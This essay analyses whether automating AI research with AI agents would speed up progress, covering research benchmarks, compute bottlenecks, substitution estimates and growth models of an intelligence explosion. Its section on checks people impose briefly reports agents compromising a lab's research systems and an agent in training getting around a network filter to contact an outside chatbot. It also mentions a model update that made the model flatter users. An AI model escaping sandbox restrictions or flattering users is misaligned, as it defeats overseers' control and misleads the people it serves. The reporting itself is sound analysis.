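The most impressive whole project by AI agents is Anthropic's work on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, in which the agents did far better than two researchers. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the project is more like TasteVal than the open questions Kirgis and colleagues set. The agents' method was also scored on small models, which may be why it transferred poorly to larger ones.

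A second test covers the small decisions researchers make every day. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

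These were moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If we take the 64 and 20 percent figures at face value, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is still real progress on the hard moments, and a model can be worth consulting without being better on average, as long as either it or the researcher can recognise those moments.

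Anthropic's largest gain came on the narrowest task, in which each new model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI model without changing the results. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these speedups depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that they don't carry over to real training runs. The speedups are also weak evidence of originality, because the model knows exactly what it is trying to improve and can time every attempt.

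### Originality that is cheap to check

Mathematical results are generally harder to evaluate than a program's running time but easier to evaluate than a research paper. A proof or construction can be new to everyone and still be easy to check, sometimes by a computer in seconds. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, relies on automatic checking. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores every version, and the best versions are then changed further. Si and colleagues credit it with new algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and better constructions for open mathematical problems.

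Such results count against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. But a result can be new without being important, though people often confuse the two. Mathematicians had chosen the problems, and a checker can confirm that a construction works but not that anyone needed it. Checking is also slower in AI research, where nobody can verify in seconds that a new architecture is better.

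### Is taste just one more capability?

Anthropic accepts that choosing which problems to work on, a skill its models lack, might be the skill that matters most. But it argues that research taste may be like other abilities that AI systems once lacked and later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny. TasteVal makes this more plausible, because designing experiments also used to count as taste, and models went from far below the experts to slightly above them at it within about three years.

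The case against is that current training may give models nothing from which to learn which problems to choose. Models improve fastest where each attempt gets a quick score, but it may take months or years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and then only if somebody worked on it. Li and Chen also observe that papers give the final idea and leave out the failed attempts, the order of events and the reasons for each change of direction. Even a model that has read every paper has therefore seen very few of the decisions behind the ideas. Li and Chen compared 35 existing research agents and found that none kept a full record of what had changed in an idea, which evidence had changed it and why.

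This gap is partly fixable. Li and Chen propose that researchers record their reasoning as they work, and the laboratories already have transcripts of their staff working with AI. Models may also be better at judging research than at doing it. The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues identified many of the faults that experts found, and developers could use reviewers like these to train an agent. But both papers in that experiment were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. There is reason to doubt that they would. In ten of the 26 pairs of ideas that Li and Chen compared, a judge working from the text alone preferred an untested rewrite to the version that researchers had carried out. An agent trained on such a judge's preferences would learn to write attractive proposals, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already do in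 2024.

Anthropic's second reply is that AI can speed up research even if it never acquires good research taste. People would choose the directions, and each person would guide far more work than before. This argument is better supported than the first because it requires only skills that AI has already shown in the experiments. The size of the speedup depends on how much frontier research consists of improving a known score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Research would also still depend on people and the hours they work.

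AI systems could eventually learn from experience what the research record lacks. A laboratory that ran 1,000 month-long automated projects at a time would see the outcomes of 12,000 choices in a year, far more than any scientist sees in a career. But it would have to pay for all the experiments, including those on bad problems, and judging projects after a month would favour ideas that produce results quickly. A system trained on those outcomes might have learned to ignore the balance between model size and the amount of training text, which hardly mattered until models were large.

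## What would still slow AI research without the human limits?

Automated researchers with excellent taste would still have to share a limited number of chips and wait for experiments to finish. They would also need permission for the largest training runs, as long as people require it. As thinking gets faster, these delays take up a larger share of the remaining time. Amdahl's law describes how this limits the overall speedup.

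### How one slow step limits the whole

If a share p of a project's time goes on work that becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and coding, and the other ten waiting for computers. If they work 3.7 times faster, which is the gain from working every hour of the week, the 90 days shrink to about 24. The project then takes about 34 days, which is 2.9 times faster. If the thinking and coding took no time at all, the ten days of waiting would remain, so the project would be ten times faster.

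| Share of the time that speeds up | Work 3.7 times faster | Work 30 times faster | Work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.9 times | 7.7 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.6 times | 23 times | 100 times |

Never resting still provides most of its gain unless waiting takes up a large part of the project. The much larger gains that forecasters expect from fast thinking depend far more on how much time is spent waiting. If waiting takes up half the time, a researcher who thinks 30 times faster achieves little more than one who doesn't sleep.

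The law assumes that the steps follow one another and that nobody changes the plan. A laboratory with plenty of capacity for thinking would change the plan, for instance by analysing each experiment more thoroughly and running fewer. How much automated researchers speed up research therefore depends on how well thinking can replace whatever is scarce.

### Experiments and long training runs

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious scarce input. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's share was ten percent in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product. Frontier companies have many plausible directions to try, and they spend heavily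 to find out which ones work.

Better ideas can replace some of this spending. A good researcher picks more informative experiments and runs them on smaller models. On TasteVal's small problems, the best model needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert. The evidence is less encouraging at larger scales. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules for how performance improves with size) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have a great deal of compute. If better ideas could easily make up for a lack of compute, we would expect poorer laboratories to have found more of these. But rich laboratories also hire many of the best researchers, so we can't tell how much of their success came from compute and how much from talent.

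In a November survey, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people took part. They apparently consider a team with agents and 70 percent of its chips about as productive as a team with all its chips and no agents. This opinion concerns a modest trade over a short period, and it may not hold for a team with a thousand times as many agents and no additional chips.

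Training runs also take time that faster thinking can't shorten. If a team spends 30 days preparing a model and 60 days training it, making the preparation 30 times faster cuts the total from 90 days to 61. Using more chips shortens the run only while the work can be divided among them. A better algorithm can train the same model faster on the same hardware, but a company might use the saving to train a larger model in the original time instead. The length of a run is therefore partly a business decision, and it affects how quickly one improvement can contribute to the next.

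### Chips to run the researchers

Automated researchers need inference compute for as long as they work. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices it charges customers. By October the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth.

This use started from almost nothing. Latent Space (2026) reproduces OpenAI figures in which the median user in OpenAI's research department generated 56 times as much output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gives a 124-fold increase between December and August for the typical research employee. These figures measure the agents' output, not their share of the company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on inference for research.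 The agents' share can't grow a hundredfold for long, because an activity that uses one percent of the chips would need all of them after growing that much, leaving none for experiments.

Ideas substitute well for this kind of compute, since software that runs a model more efficiently lets the same chips run more AI researchers. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol made several such improvements autonomously. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, the model helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent, so the same budget buys 25 percent more work. That saving is useful but small compared with the growth in demand, as the median researcher's use roughly quadrupled between August and October.

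### Data

Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open language models, thinks forecasts of rapid self-improvement neglect data. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he describes research as poking around in data, building intuitions and occasionally gambling on a large training run. When his team trained the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, which an agent trying only to raise one score would have had no reason to look for.

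Better ideas can let models learn more from existing data. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* for the view that most algorithmic progress is of this kind. If so, a data shortage would not stop progress. For mathematics and code, laboratories can also generate new problems and check the answers automatically.

But some information has to come from outside the laboratory. To learn whether people find a model useful over months of work, a company has to let them use it. Lambert gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and he doubts that AI supervision would catch such a fault. Thinking harder about old data can't fully replace this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI systems could quickly get better at improving algorithms but improve more slowly at most other work.

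### Chips and power

Anthropic says that chip manufacturing, the expansion of electricity grids and the connections between chips could limit progress even if AI systems became good enough to do the research. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland expect growth in compute to slow by around 2030 unless very impressive AI arrives first, because further growth would need extreme investment and chip factories have limited capacity.

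If a laboratory's research became valuable enough, it could still get more chips by outbidding other users, even if no one made more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company with 10 percent of the supply could increase its share at most tenfold.

Ideas can also improve chips. OpenAI designed a chip called Jalapeño, which generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with in tests on three models. But OpenAI planned to start using it only at the end of the year, because a finished design still has to be manufactured. Ideas that make software more efficient reduce the need for hardware sooner, because a laboratory can run new software on its existing chips the same day.

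### Can labour replace compute?

Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute, a company uses σ percent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can keep raising its research effort by adding labour. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute eventually caps research effort, even if the laboratory keeps adding labour.

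Small differences in σ matter a lot when labour becomes abundant. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and a laboratory then gets 30 times as much labour with the same chips. Its research effort grows 10.5-fold if σ is 2 and 5.5-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, effort grows only 1.9-fold, and no amount of extra labour can more than double it. In this last case, the economists' equation is the same as Amdahl's law with p at 50 percent.

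*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The basic version treats compute as an input in its own right and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

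The two versions give different results because a calculation became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, while an experiment near frontier size became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies moved their spending from staff to compute. Judged by the price of a calculation, that looks like substitution, since companies bought more of what had become cheap. But if the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, companies spent a growing share of their money on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

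The data can't show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the definitions differ. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

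The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe all these results as similar, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. Both also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' later paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

Automated researchers might also change the relationship. If they were better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from smaller ones, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes this skill but holds it constant.

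### A company with one week to work

Greenblatt and Lifland ask what would happen if researchers became slower. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing, measured in years of work by one H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a frontier company | A typical mix for a company that has grown quickly | The world's 100 best |
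| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a frontier company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after replacing its staff with AI systems that think 50 times faster than people. Such a system does 50 years of thinking in a calendar year, and to it the chips seem to run 50 times slower. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the 50.

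Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of work in at most about a tenth of its year. They argue that if losing that much speed, staff and talent makes a company ten times less productive, gaining at least as much should make it at least ten times more productive. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20 times. Someone who expects SlowCorp to be far less productive but AutomatedCorp to be only a little faster has to explain why extra speed would stop helping right at the speed of today's researchers.

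Greenblatt and Lifland use wheat to illustrate a possible explanation. A farm would grow far less with a hundredth of its water, but hardly more with a hundred times as much. The equation for σ behaves the same way. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes research about 26 times slower, while multiplying it by 50 doesn't quite double the speed. SlowCorp could therefore be slowed severely even if AutomatedCorp gained very little.

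Companies also have a reason to be near that turning point, because they buy chips and hire staff until an extra dollar would be equally useful spent on either. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that companies can't hire people who think much faster, whatever the salary. They add that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, without the field passing through a narrow range where compute and labor were in balance.

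A commenter on the post objected that the number of experiments near frontier size limits research, and that this number hadn't grown with compute. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point. The commenter asked whether anybody could have developed reasoning models or the use of software tools by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show any benefit.

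Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a final model with about a thousandth of the training compute and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which very fast researchers might soon make up. The commenter agreed that this was plausible. The plan would fail if the most important discoveries appear only in very large models.

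SlowCorp also has a handicap with no counterpart at AutomatedCorp. Each of its employees has 625,000 chips, and a week is too short for a normal large training run, so today's methods would hardly work there. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed better methods. The thought experiment helps expose inconsistent guesses, but its starting assumption of a tenfold slowdown is also a guess.

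### Does friction grow with the number of agents?

Even with enough chips, a large group of AI agents may waste much of its effort. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that adding agents and compute also adds loss and repetition, so he expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Agents built on similar models propose similar solutions. He writes that a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day.

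Growth models often represent the duplication with an exponent, λ. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress when λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, 100 times the effort would make progress ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for an even larger penalty at AutomatedCorp, counting the 50-fold increase in staff as only about a threefold gain. Most of the speed-up they expect therefore comes from faster thinking and better researchers, so duplication alone doesn't rule it out.

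Lambert also doubts that agents are best at the work that matters most. Agents can lower a model's test error, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. In the later stages of training, he says, over 90 percent of the challenge is getting the last one to three percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, many people expected AutoML, the automated search for better model designs, to change research, but it never changed his job.

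Automated researchers can remove friction as well as add it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A person also can't think of 400 tasks a day for agents to do. Agents can get around this limit by assigning tasks to other agents, though Lambert expects models to have the same difficulty.

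These examples show agents solving well-defined technical problems. Lambert's objection is strongest where several goals conflict and somebody has to decide what a good model is. An agent that clears a queue of broken experiments saves everyone time, but if 400 agents each improve a different score, their changes may not work together.

### Checks that people impose

Anthropic has found that human review is now a bottleneck in its own work. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose a change once took eight hours to write and two to review. If writing becomes eight times faster, the total falls from ten hours to three, and review takes two thirds of that time.

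Human code review is slow because engineers can read only so fast, but having them read every change is a choice. Anthropic now has Claude check each proposed change as well. In a test on old code, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. People had missed all of those bugs, so the automated check adds something, but it would still have missed the other two thirds. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may also overlook its own typical mistakes. Dropping human review would save time, but nobody has measured the risk well.

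Restricting agents' access to large amounts of compute is more clearly a choice. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give agents unrestricted use of billions of dollars' worth of chips, because most of that compute already goes to improvements that people are fairly confident will work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A manager can approve a large run in minutes, so human speed causes little delay unless thousands of agents are asking. Managers cause longer delays when they refuse a run or wait for better evidence.

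Safety testing involves both kinds of limit. Some tests take time because they need long runs or human experts, and automated researchers could shorten parts of them. Companies and governments decide how much evidence to require before going ahead. OpenAI raised its standards in the summer of 2026 and now requires stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training. The time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September.

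The most drastic checks were the training pauses of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. New restrictions on the model Astra followed on August 7. In the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. This slowed that line of research, but about 85 percent of the freed chips went to other models.

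In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic also announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in training got around a network filter on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using agents more heavily than before the pause, and by November its staff were discussing the ideas behind a model called GPT-6.2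 Astra. Neither fact shows when training resumed, because the researchers may have used less capable models and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been trained before the pause.

People chose these pauses, and running research around the clock wouldn't have shortened them. If automation made research ten times faster, a two-week pause would mean losing 20 weeks of progress at the old rate, so a company would be under more pressure to avoid one. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but there is no way to verify this yet.

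## Would removing the limits speed up progress once or keep speeding it up?

Even if chips, training time and human approval allowed research to go much faster, the speedup could still be a one-time gain. For progress to keep getting faster, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists usually study this with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general.

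### The growth equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, which we can think of as the number of researchers multiplied by the hours they work. δ is a constant that sets how productive each unit of labour is.

The exponent λ accounts for work that researchers duplicate, and is 1 if they duplicate none. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, A drops out of the equation and the same staff adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

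Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δL^λ/A^β. More research labour raises this rate, and past progress lowers it. Steady growth therefore requires labour to keep growing, and efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as labour. This ratio is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when labour rises by one percent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort grow. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort triples every year. They assume that efficiency also triples every year, which makes the return about 1.

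### What 3.7 times the hours would be worth

If every AI researcher worked all 168 hours of the week instead of 45, without tiring, labour would jump by a factor of 3.7 and then keep tripling every year as before. The table shows what happens if λ and β are both 1 and labour is the only input.

| Year after the change | Growth in efficiency that year | Efficiency compared with no change | Lead at the end of the year |
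|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4-fold | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| 2 | 3.6-fold | 3.4 times | 13 months |
| 3 | 3.2-fold | 3.6 times | 14 months |
| Eventually | 3-fold | 3.7 times | 14 months |

Growth is fastest at the start, but the researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. Within a few years growth returns to about threefold a year, though the lead remains. If λ and β were both 0.5, the final lead would be the same, but efficiency would be only 1.9 times as high after the first year.

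The 14 months are the time something that triples every year takes to grow by a factor of 3.7. Without the change, the field would have had that much research effort 14 months later anyway.

The gain is smaller if research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour makes up a third of research effort, 3.7 times the labour multiplies total effort by the cube root of 3.7, or about 1.55, and the lead shrinks to about five months.

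These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the true exponents and the equation ignores the time experiments take. They show that a single gain can be large without changing long-run growth. Thirty copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, would multiply labour by 900. With labour as the only input and both exponents at 1, that would eventually add about six years of progress, four of them in the first month. This would be close to a discontinuity, but growth would then return to threefold a year. With labour at a third of effort, the same change would add about two years of progress in total, six months of it in the first month.

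### When the researchers are software

So far, labour has grown for reasons outside the equation. If AI systems do the research, progress itself can supply more labour, because a laboratory can run more copies of a more efficient model on the same chips. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord writes labour as L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the researchers. Here A has to stand for the efficiency of both training and running models, so the argument assumes that the two improve together.

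Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δC^λA^(λ−β). With C fixed, it rises as efficiency improves if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23 percent. If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling lowers it by 19 percent.

Not needing sleep multiplies labour by the same 3.7 at every level of efficiency, so it doesn't change the difference between λ and β. It speeds up an acceleration that would have happened anyway, or the early part of a slowdown, but it can't turn one into the other. An automated researcher's night work is arguably in the equation already, because C includes everything the chips can do around the clock.

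Copying is different because its benefit grows. Working hours can't exceed 168 a week, but each gain in efficiency lets the laboratory run more researchers, who then look for the next gain. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the researchers become cheaper to run without becoming cleverer. Research that also made them cleverer would strengthen the feedback.

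Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He divides the boost an improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and shrink if it's below 1. In the simplest version of his model, more staff or money speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI research has become self-amplifying, and research that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress at first.

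Sharing matters in this model too, because the field as a whole can be above the threshold even when each laboratory is below it. This can happen if an improvement at one laboratory makes the others more productive and some of the benefit comes back to the first.

### Do the returns look high enough?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the most detailed case that removing the limits might keep speeding up progress. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do every research task and hardware then stayed fixed.

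Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second, the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

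To find out which version is more realistic, Eth and Davidson use r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The dividing line between the versions is an r of 1. They rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with the number of researchers in several fields.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
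| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate of r for computer vision, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates leave out some improvements made after the main training run and most new capabilities. Eth and Davidson think including each of these could as much as double r, so they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

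They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because their method counts only researchers, even though computing power also grew enormously over the years in the data. The method therefore credits researchers with discoveries that may have needed more chips. Researchers could also look for easy improvements at each new scale of computing, whereas on fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same scale. The dividing line falls well inside the revised range, so the historical data doesn't establish that progress would accelerate.

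Counting compute as an input makes the case for accelerating growth even weaker. Cunningham and colleagues count it and get a return of about 1, which is the threshold for acceleration. Automated researchers would also add to only part of the research effort. If labour is a third of that effort and the supply of experiments stays fixed, λ/β has to be above 3, rather than 1, for growth to accelerate.

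Eth and Davidson reply that the number of experiments wouldn't stay fixed, because a more efficient algorithm also reduces the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This helps if small experiments are informative enough, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differed on that point.

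Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only large models. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only as long as training compute keeps up, so progress eventually stops if hardware is fixed. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected more chips every year. If chips were scarce for a long time, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller models.

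Software progress could be fast even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63 percent as long as the one before, and the fifth takes less than five days.

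### Fifteen percent per point

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues propose a way to check for self-sustaining acceleration before AI has taken over all the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and ask how much one more point helps researchers.

The loop has three links. First, more research effort produces more efficiency, with a return of about 1. Second, more efficiency produces more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a threefold gain in efficiency is worth about seven index points, based on the relationship between training compute and index scores. The third link is the effect of a more capable model on research effort. The loop can sustain an acceleration only if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15 percent, because producing a point takes roughly that gain in efficiency.

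Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about nine percent per point, compounded. Reaching 15 percent per point would have taken more than a ninefold gain.

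The true figure for the period is probably lower than nine percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be two to four percent per point over the same range. Research also needs compute, so making staff more productive raises research effort by a smaller proportion.

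But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, though they don't claim the whole gain came that late. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, from a study of pretraining, the long first stage of training. They also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages together. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be about seven percent, which is below the estimate of nine percent. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is reasonable given the numbers they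 chose, but other published numbers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. Including this loop makes acceleration easier, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to work more slowly. The loop isn't strictly self-sustaining, because it depends on a growing supply of hardware.

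### Growth spurts

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary growth spurts.

Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5 percent. Progress speeds up while the improvable process still uses a large share of the compute, then stalls because the other process hasn't changed.

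A spurt of progress can also end because there is little left to improve, as when a program already uses most of a chip's capacity. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures. In the NanoGPT speedrun, agents did well only on small budgets, which suggests that even these gains can run out quickly.

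The acceleration might also be narrow, with AI improving much faster at optimising algorithms than at most other work. Efficiency gains would then accelerate without a similar change in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities. But a narrow system might discover something generally useful, such as a way for models to keep learning while they work.

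A temporary speedup would still leave a lasting gain. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, feedback is strong enough to amplify progress for a while, then weakens as ideas run out. AI reaches his marker for broad human-level competence after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. Even feedback that is always too weak to amplify itself brings the date forward by more than two and a half years. Burtsev chose these settings to show how the model behaves, so the years aren't forecasts.

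### How short can a cycle get?

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to find the next. But a laboratory has to develop an improvement, build it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote.

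In the continuous equation with L = CA, growth that accelerates always reaches infinity by some finite date. With separate cycles, this can happen only if infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, so they have to shorten quickly enough that their total length stays finite. The table compares three cases that start with a six-month cycle.

| Length of the first four cycles, in months | Time for 100 cycles | Time for infinitely many |
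|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 50 years | Unlimited |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 | 31 months | Unlimited |
| 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Just under 12 months | 12 months |

In the middle row, cycles approach zero length, but their total length still grows without limit. Only the last row allows an asymptote. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the total improvement grows without limit. If cycles have a minimum length, there is no asymptote, even if each improvement is far bigger than the last.

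Researchers who never sleep can shorten only the part of the cycle that consists of their own work. In the earlier example, a team spends 30 days preparing a model and 60 days training it. Suppose each 90-day cycle improves efficiency enough to triple it in a year. Working around the clock cuts the preparation to about eight days and the cycle to 68. If each cycle still brings the same percentage gain, efficiency grows 4.3-fold a year. If preparation took no time at all, efficiency would grow 5.2-fold, and only shorter training could raise that further. Assuming equal gains is optimistic, because Jones' equation implies that they would shrink as ideas got harder to find.

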